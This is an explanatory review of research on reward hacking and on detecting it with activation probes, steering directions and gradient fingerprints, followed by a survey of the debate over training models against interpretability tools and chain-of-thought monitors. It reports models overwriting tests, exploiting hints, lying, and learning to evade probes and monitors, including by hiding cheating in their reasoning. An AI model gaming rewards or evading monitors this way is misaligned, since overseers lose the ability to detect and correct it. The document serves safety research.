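The best judge eliminated hacking on the biographies but did not restore all the benefits of training. The share of claims that the checker could confirm was 23% before training. It was 11% after training without a detector, 32% after training with the judge, and 49% after training without the loophole.

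The biography probe caught 68% of hacks in tests before training but only about 30% of those that appeared during training. Screening and easier problems made its results slightly worse. The probe was trained on an unrelated dataset, whereas Goodfire's probes, which also detected false statements, were trained on the policy's own answers to similar prompts. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that no method fully prevented reward hacking without affecting performance. Even the improved designs needed some labelled examples from the task to set their thresholds.

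### Discounting the reward by a "shortcut" score

Wu and Tang also proposed using a direction in the policy's activations to reduce the advantage of likely hacks. They wrote 80 pairs of sentences on subjects other than programming. One sentence in each pair expressed an intention to take an illegitimate shortcut, and the other an intention to do the job properly. They used 60 of the pairs to compute the direction, subtracting the average activation for the proper sentences from the average for the shortcut sentences. The direction correctly separated all 20 remaining pairs.

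An answer's shortcut score is the projection of its activation vector onto this direction. The training program converts this score to z, the number of standard deviations by which it exceeds the average score of answers to the same prompt. The paper describes taking the activations from the last token of the prompt, but those are identical for every answer to the same prompt, so the activations used for the score presumably come from the answer itself.

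If z is positive, the program lowers the reward r in one of two ways before calculating the advantages:

Additive: r′ = r − αz

Multiplicative: r′ = r (1 − α σ(z))

The table gives results after training with the loophole, with α = 2. The test problems for measuring accuracy had no loophole.

| Method | Hacking, Phi-4-mini | Accuracy, Phi-4-mini | Hacking, Llama-3.2-3B | Accuracy, Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
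| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the direction while writing answers | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Additive | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplicative | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

Ordinary training without the loophole reached 15.2% and 6.8%, so the multiplicative version recovered most of the lost accuracy.

Wu and Tang attribute the multiplicative version's advantage to a discount that falls mainly on high rewards. The formula suggests another reason. When α = 2, the multiplier is negative for any positive z, because σ(z) is above 0.5, so the method acts more like a strong penalty than a discount. A hack with z = 1 earns −1.6, compared with 1.5 under the additive version, while an honest failure with a below-average score earns 0.5. At α = 1, the same hack would still earn 0.94 under the multiplicative version, more than the honest failure. This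 fits the drop in Phi-4-mini's hacking rate from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2.

The negative multiplier also applies to correct, honest answers with above-average scores. In training without the loophole, this hardly affected Phi-4-mini's accuracy, which was 15.0%. But z compares answers within a group, so about half of them are not penalised even when all are hacks. The policy can then gain by writing the kind of hack that scores lowest.

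It is also unclear how well the direction would withstand longer training. Wu and Tang found that it hardly changed when they re-extracted it from policies trained with and without the loophole. But they did not include policies trained on the shortcut score in that comparison, where drift would be most likely.

### When reading the answer is enough

Using a probe makes little sense if a simpler check works as well. In the small arithmetic experiment described earlier, where the policy learned to copy a wrong number from the prompt, a probe trained to detect the copying reached an AUROC of 0.998. But a program that compared the answer with the number in the prompt detected every case, and the size of the answer alone gave an AUROC of 0.98. A probe reached only 0.565 before the policy started to write, when an early warning would have been useful.

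Test overwriting is also visible in the answer, and a short program can detect it by checking whether the code defines the test function. Wong and colleagues needed a cheat they could identify exactly to measure their detectors' mistakes. In practice, a probe would be most useful against cheats that nobody has thought to search for or that leave no clear trace in the text.

### Choosing training data by gradient fingerprints

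*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (Wang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) looked for cheats of the second kind. In its mathematics and programming tasks, the prompt contained a disguised hint that gave away the answer. The policy could use the hint while writing reasoning that looked genuine. In a third task, based on multiple-choice logic questions from a law-school admission test, the policy could guess.

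Their method describes each answer by the change that training on it would make to the policy:

1. It adds small LoRA matrices to the five layers where activations change most from one layer to the next.
2. It calculates the gradient of −log π(y) for the answer y with respect to the weights in these matrices.
3. It compresses the gradient with a fixed random matrix and scales the result to length 1. This is the answer's fingerprint.
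4. It divides the fingerprints into two clusters and has a strong language model inspect the 16 answers nearest the centre of each, to decide which cluster contains the cheats.

An answer's cheating score depends on its squared distances to the two centres, d_c for the cheating cluster and d_h for the honest one:

S = exp(−d_c) / (exp(−d_c) + exp(−d_h)).

With distances of 0.4 and 1.0, the score is about 0.65. This method computes its gradient from the policy's own probabilities and uses it only to describe an answer. Training never differentiates the cheating score.

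On the programming and logic tasks, the fingerprints reached an F1 score of about 80%. F1 combines the share of cheats found with the share of flagged answers that are cheats. The best alternative, TRACE, reached about 60%. It cuts the reasoning short to test how early the policy can give the rewarded answer. A language model that read the reasoning scored about 40% on logic and 10% on programming. On mathematics, the fingerprints also did better than clustering the activations themselves. They became less reliable once more than 90% of the answers were cheats, because the clustering method tends to form groups of similar size.

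To use the fingerprints in training, Wang and colleagues stopped reinforcement learning before cheating became dominant. They sampled new answers from that policy, kept those with a correct final answer, discarded those the fingerprints marked as likely cheats, and trained the policy to imitate the rest. The table gives accuracy after this training. For mathematics and programming, an answer counts only if it stays correct when the hint is wrong.

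| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without the hints | 48.4% | 36.5% | – |
| Reinforcement learning continued with the loophole | 5.7% | 16.2% | 44.3% |
| Policy at the stopping point | 30.5% | 19.6% | 45.6% |
| Imitating a random selection | 32.0% | 15.9% | 48.3% |
| Imitating answers selected by TRACE | 35.0% | 15.4% | 50.4% |
| Imitating answers selected by fingerprints | 37.1% | 23.3% | 53.5% |

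Selecting by fingerprints gave the best result on every task. On mathematics, 88% of the selected answers stayed correct when the hint was wrong, compared with 71% of those TRACE selected. Some of the improvement on mathematics and logic came from the extra training, since random selection also helped. On programming, random selection lowered accuracy, so choosing good examples mattered more there.

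On mathematics, stopping early helped more than the fingerprints did. Continued training with the loophole had lowered accuracy by 42.7 points compared with training without hints. The whole procedure recovered 31.4 of those points, 24.8 from stopping early and 6.6 from the fingerprints and the imitation step. The policy also went through only one round of selection, so it could not adjust its answers in response to the detector's verdicts. The experiment therefore does not show whether fingerprints would keep detecting cheating under the repeated training pressure that made the probes and judges fail in the test-overwriting runs.

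## The dispute over training on a model's internals

AI safety researchers criticized Goodfire's hallucination training in February 2026 because probes on a model's activations supplied the reward. In *Don't Fight Backprop*, an interview on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath of Goodfire presented the method as the first demonstration of a broader plan to control what models learn during training. Some critics objected less to the research than to the prospect of Goodfire selling such methods to the leading AI companies. They wanted those companies to reserve interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal workings, for testing.

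### Why critics want to keep internals for testing

When developers penalise a policy for setting off a detector, the policy can raise its reward either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving in ways the detector misses. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made this argument in 2022. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, an essay that reviews the dispute, quotes his conclusion: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability."

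The detector then loses its value as evidence. Suppose a developer thinks training is equally likely to have removed some cheating or only hidden it. If the detector would flag nothing in either case, its result leaves those odds unchanged. If a separate detector would still catch the hidden cheating 90% of the time, and it also flags nothing, the chance that the cheating is gone rises to about 91%.

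Critics add that developers have few separate ways to detect bad behavior. They can check a language model's answers, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering) and its activations. Developers already train on the answers, and a model might plan something harmful without revealing it in them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, therefore argued in 2025 that developers should train only on the final output. He called training on the process behind the output, or on the tools for studying that process, "the most forbidden technique".

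The best-known experiment on this question involved the chain of thought instead of activations. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes how OpenAI researchers trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when a monitor found signs of cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to cheat without making this obvious in the reasoning. However, the monitor had no access to the model's code edits or other actions. Josh Levy, commenting on the study, argued that this made hiding the intention the easiest option. With a monitor that also covered the actions, solving the problems honestly might have been easier.

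John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, goes further than Mowshowitz and also opposes training on human ratings of outputs. Such training rewards bad behaviour that looks good, so the remaining problems are the ones people find hardest to notice. He would prefer to write the desired goals directly into a model's internals, but researchers would need to understand those internals far better than they do now.

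### Keeping a measure in reserve

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed a narrower condition in a comment on the essay. He saw no strong principled reason to train on behaviour but not on the chain of thought. He thought the important thing was for developers to keep at least one test and never train on it or anything remotely similar. He considered the chain of thought the best candidate for such a test, and thought several tests would be better than one.

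The similarity between detectors matters because similar detectors can miss the same cheating. Suppose a developer trains on one detector and keeps another in reserve, each misses 10% of cheating, and training removes only the cheating that the first detector catches. The reserve detector then catches 90% of the remaining cheating if the two detectors' mistakes are unrelated, but none of it if their mistakes are the same. Two probes trained on the same examples might make nearly the same mistakes.

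How developers use the reserve test matters as well. The essay summarises a calculation by Matt MacDermott, in which 90% of a developer's ideas for training would produce a misaligned model, meaning one with goals the developer did not intend. A test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones, but training can easily find ways around it. If the developer makes passing the test part of the training objective, every model passes and only about 10% are aligned. If the developer instead tries one idea after another and discards the models that fail, the share of aligned models among those that pass is

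0.1 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1) = 50%.

Only 18% of models pass, so the developer needs between five and six complete training runs on average to get one that does. That would be very expensive for a large model. The calculation assumes that earlier test results do not influence what the developer tries next. A developer who keeps adjusting the training until a model passes is also optimising against the test, though much more slowly than a training algorithm would.

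### Nanda's case for research

Neel Nanda replied to the critics in February 2026 that every training signal is an imperfect proxy for good behaviour. He saw no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid training on internals, and thought that experiments should settle which proxies are safe. Internals might also help developers specify things that are hard to judge from outputs, such as whether a model behaved well only because it recognised that it was being tested. This argument counts against Mowshowitz's rule but not Wentworth's position, because Wentworth also objects to training on outputs.

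Nanda also argued that a detector only has to be harder to fool than the desired behaviour is to learn, because training usually finds the easiest way to raise the reward. This may help explain why Goodfire's policy, which could easily learn to withdraw doubtful claims, held up better than the Countdown policy, which had trouble improving its arithmetic.

Experiments with lie detectors fit this argument. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* summarises work by Cundy and Gleave (2025) in which a detector on the model's activations helped to label the training data, which favoured undetected lies. When models were trained with reinforcement learning and the detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, they learned to evade it and lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80% of lies, when the KL penalty was strong, or when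 they learned from a fixed set of comparisons.

Combining different detectors can make evasion even harder. The essay also describes an experiment in which Anthropic trained its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 to hide security flaws in code. The model used its reasoning to design subtler flaws when the monitor read only the code, and to argue that the code was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. Reasoning no longer helped when the model had to get past both monitors. But a developer who trains on every available detector has no unused one left to check the model with.

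Nanda was more worried about retraining a probe during training, for example every 100 updates. The policy can evade a fixed probe by encoding the same information along a different direction in its activations, but a new probe can probably find it there afterwards. If the developer keeps retraining the probe, each new version can detect the information in its latest direction, and continued training may then favour activations that no such probe can read. He acknowledged that retraining would probably make the method more effective in the short term.

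One commenter doubted that each retraining was riskier than the last, arguing that a model that had already moved information to another linear direction would probably do so again. Nanda replied that repeated retraining puts much more pressure on probes' ability to read the information at all. Fel and colleagues' comparison of fixed and updated probes gives limited support to Nanda's reply.

### Reserve detectors and the burden of proof

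Bronson Schoen, another safety researcher, replied that internals are a special case because they are the last thing a developer can check. A developer who trains on outputs can still check the chain of thought, and one who trains on the chain of thought can still check the activations. If bad behaviour seems to disappear after training on the activations, the model may have learned to hide it there too.

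Nanda answered that "internals" covers many different tools. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations, might still work. He also questioned how much developers stand to lose, since he did not yet trust any lie detector and considered the use of interpretability in safety testing experimental. These doubts weaken the case for protecting current detectors, but also the case for training on them, because an unreliable lie detector makes a poor reward.

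Schoen also expected companies to adopt any useful method unless someone had already shown that it hides misbehaviour. He thought the companies should instead have to show that it does not. As an example, he wrote that Anthropic originally trained on the chain of thought and that OpenAI still did so in one of its safety methods without showing that the reasoning stayed reliable.

Nanda thought outsiders could easily test whether a method hides misbehaviour, but would find it harder to show that this matters, either because the method fails at its purpose or because it breaks a tool that people rely on. His approach depends on someone doing this research before companies adopt the method, while Schoen's would delay adoption even when the method is harmless.

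Nanda expected little immediate risk because large companies' training software is difficult to change. When a commenter asked why a developer could not just add a probe's score to the reward, he conceded that this version would be only fairly annoying to build. Another commenter estimated that it would take a few days at most. Nanda later added that reward models are basically probes, which also suggested the change was feasible. If probes prove useful, technical difficulty is therefore unlikely to keep them out of training for long.

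### Does a probe survive training?

Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, measured how well probes worked after a model had trained on their scores. They had Gemma-3-1B, a small language model without safety training, respond to toxic online comments. A separate text classifier labelled its responses as toxic or not. The probes were logistic regressions trained to predict these labels from the average activations in one layer.

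They tested two training methods. The first was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers. Before training, the model wrote five answers to each of 10,000 comments. A probe then selected the answer with the lowest toxicity score as the preferred one, y⁺, and the answer with the highest score as the rejected one, y⁻. DPO minimises

−log σ(β log [π(y⁺) / π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻) / π₀(y⁻)]),

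where π₀ is the original model and β, set to 0.1, controls how strongly training keeps the policy near it. The probe only decides which answer is preferred, so no gradient passes through it. All the scores also come from the original model's activations, as they would with a frozen copy.

The other method was supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce given texts, in this case toxic comments. Wehner and Fritz added the probe's score to the usual loss:

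−log π(x) + λ p(h).

Here x is a comment, h is the average activation for the batch of training text, p is the probe's estimate of toxicity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe's weights stay fixed, but the gradient passes through it to the model. The comments are fixed too, so the model can't lower the penalty by writing something milder. It can lower it only by changing its activations, the kind of evasion that score-only training does not directly reward.

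In the table, held-out probes were fitted on separate data and were not used to train the model. Retrained probes were fitted after training, on the trained model's activations. Before training, 22% to 23% of the model's responses were toxic.

| Training | Toxic responses | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier picks the pairs | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
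| DPO, one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Fine-tuning, no penalty | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Fine-tuning, one probe | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Fine-tuning, ten probes | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

After direct preference optimization (DPO) with a probe, toxicity fell by more than a third and the probe still worked well. Held-out and retrained probes did worse when a text classifier had picked the preference pairs than when a probe had. Wehner and Fritz suggest that preference training with a probe encourages the model to preserve the features the probe relies on. But the DPO loss contains only the probabilities of the two answers, so the model learns nothing about the ranking except which answer came out ahead, regardless of whether a probe or a classifier ranked them.

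Chance could explain much of the difference. Wehner and Fritz ran each version once and measured toxicity on 100 prompts. If they used the same prompts for the AUROC figures, the model trained with the classifier produced only about 11 toxic responses. An AUROC of 0.866 would then have a standard error of about 0.07, as large as the difference between 0.866 and one probe's 0.938. Oddly, the retrained probes did worse than the older held-out ones, perhaps because they had too few toxic examples to learn from.

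With one probe, the training probe's AUROC was 0.942 after fine-tuning with the penalty, compared with 0.974 without the penalty. A retrained probe reached 0.973, so a new linear probe could still recover the information. This agrees with Nanda's expectation about fixed probes and with Fel and colleagues' results.

However, the penalty was a mild test. It reduced the share of toxic responses by only three percentage points, and an apparent repeat of the ten-probe run produced 37% toxic responses instead of 35%. With penalties up to 1,000 times stronger, at least 32% of responses were still toxic.

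A probe can also fail in practice while its AUROC stays high. Wehner and Fritz think that fine-tuning lowered the probe's scores in general but kept toxic text above harmless text. Suppose training lowers the score of toxic text from 0.8 to 0.4 and that of harmless text from 0.2 to 0.05. The AUROC is still perfect, but a detector that flags text scoring above 0.5 would no longer flag any of the toxic text. The developer would have to lower the threshold, which requires some labelled examples.

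Using ten probes instead of one brought no consistent benefit. The probes were quite different from one another, with an average cosine similarity of 0.25 between their weights (1 would mean they pointed in the same direction). After DPO, the held-out AUROC was 0.994 with ten probes and 0.938 with one, but after fine-tuning with the penalty, it was slightly lower with ten. Wehner and Fritz concluded that ensembles are largely unnecessary when developers can retrain a probe afterwards.

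Retraining was possible here because a text classifier could label new responses. Retraining would be much harder with a model that conceals deception, since nobody would know which answers to label deceptive. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that toxicity is easy to detect from text and recommend repeating the experiment with deception.

They also cite Gupta and Jenner (2025), in which models learned to evade linear probes but not attention-based ones. Using an attention-based probe is unlikely to prevent evasion by itself, because Wong and colleagues' policies learned to evade a deception probe that was a small attention network.

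### Byrnes's separation of beliefs and desires

Byrnes agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about ordinary language models. In his alternative, rewards update a system's desires but not its beliefs. He bases this on human compassion. People can feel better or worse when they learn how a friend they cannot see or hear is doing. Byrnes infers that the brain's reward system responds to beliefs. If so, the brain already does something like training on its own internals.

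A simplified version of the design shows how the separation protects a probe. Let b be a list of numbers with which the system's beliefs describe a plan, and let w be its desires, the weight it gives to each number. It values the plan at

V = w · b.

Errors in prediction change how the system forms b, while rewards change only w.

Suppose b contains two numbers, one for how fully a plan completes a task and one for how deceptive it is. An honest plan is (0.8, 0) and a deceptive one is (1, 1). If w starts at (1, 0), the system values the plans at 0.8 and 1, so it tries the deceptive one. Completing the task gives a reward of 1, but the probe reads the second number and subtracts 2, so the total reward r is −1. If the system adds 0.25 (r − V) b to w, then w becomes (0.5, −0.5). The system now values the honest plan at 0.4 and the deceptive one at 0. The description of the deceptive plan has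 not changed, so the probe still works.

Byrnes's own correction applies to deceptive plans that the probe already misses. Suppose the system happens to form another deceptive plan, which its beliefs describe as (1, 0.05). With the new desires, this plan is worth 0.475, more than the honest one. It earns a reward of 1 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.9, while the honest plan earns 0.8, so the system learns to repeat the deceptive plan. The rewards reinforced this plan once it appeared, though they did not directly create its misleading description.

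One commenter suggested that compassion is hard to evade because people need an accurate understanding of others' feelings for many other purposes. Byrnes replied that this need keeps people's beliefs about others' feelings accurate, but the connection between those beliefs and desire can still weaken. For example, someone may know that a charity's advertisement shows real suffering and still get into the habit of looking away.

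Another commenter proposed approximating the design in language models with gradient routing, a technique that limits which weights a given training signal can change. Rewards based on a probe would update only the weights responsible for desires. The commenter acknowledged that such weights may not exist, and that creating them might make a model less capable. Training might still defeat the probe in a less direct way.

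A simpler restriction, training only the layers after the one a probe reads, could provide part of the same protection. In a language model, the activations at a given layer depend only on the text and the weights up to that layer. If a probe reads layer 20 and training changes only later layers, the probe's score for a given text cannot change, just as with a frozen copy. Updates from the task reward would also have to leave the earlier layers unchanged, since any change to them could make the probe's scores drift. The policy could still learn to produce new wording that misleads the probe, and it might learn the task less well.

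### OpenAI's stated practice

OpenAI's public statements come close to Kokotajlo's condition for the chain of thought. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI published initial guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends giving automated graders no access to a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to evade monitoring. It also recommends using graders to penalise attempts to exploit a test environment. OpenAI expects to revise these recommendations, and they do not prove how it trained any particular model.

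Hiding a model's reasoning from graders removes only the direct pressure on that reasoning. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so rewarding answers can change both. Other stages of training may also affect the reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* explains that OpenAI's deliberative alignment first trains a model to imitate reasoning about safety rules. In the original version, the later reinforcement learning stage hid the model's reasoning from the judge.

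OpenAI also says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. For example, a model whose chain of thought includes its intention to cheat is more monitorable than one whose chain of thought omits it.

Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. This does not show that OpenAI trained on the reasoning, because a more capable model may be better at evasion without such training. Mowshowitz expects such monitoring to lose most of its value in the cases that matter most, though he accepts that monitors with access to both reasoning and actions can still catch particular attempts at sabotage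 or escape.

OpenAI also uses activations for monitoring. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that activation probes are the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring system, which covers all its frontier reinforcement learning runs. Other models then review the reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can examine the full record and decide whether a person needs to intervene.

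In November 2026, OpenAI also signed agreements with four outside organisations to assess its models and safeguards. One is Goodfire, whose use of probes as rewards set off the February dispute. Its researchers will analyse model internals from within OpenAI, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. This independent check would be less useful if OpenAI also trained its models on similar probes.
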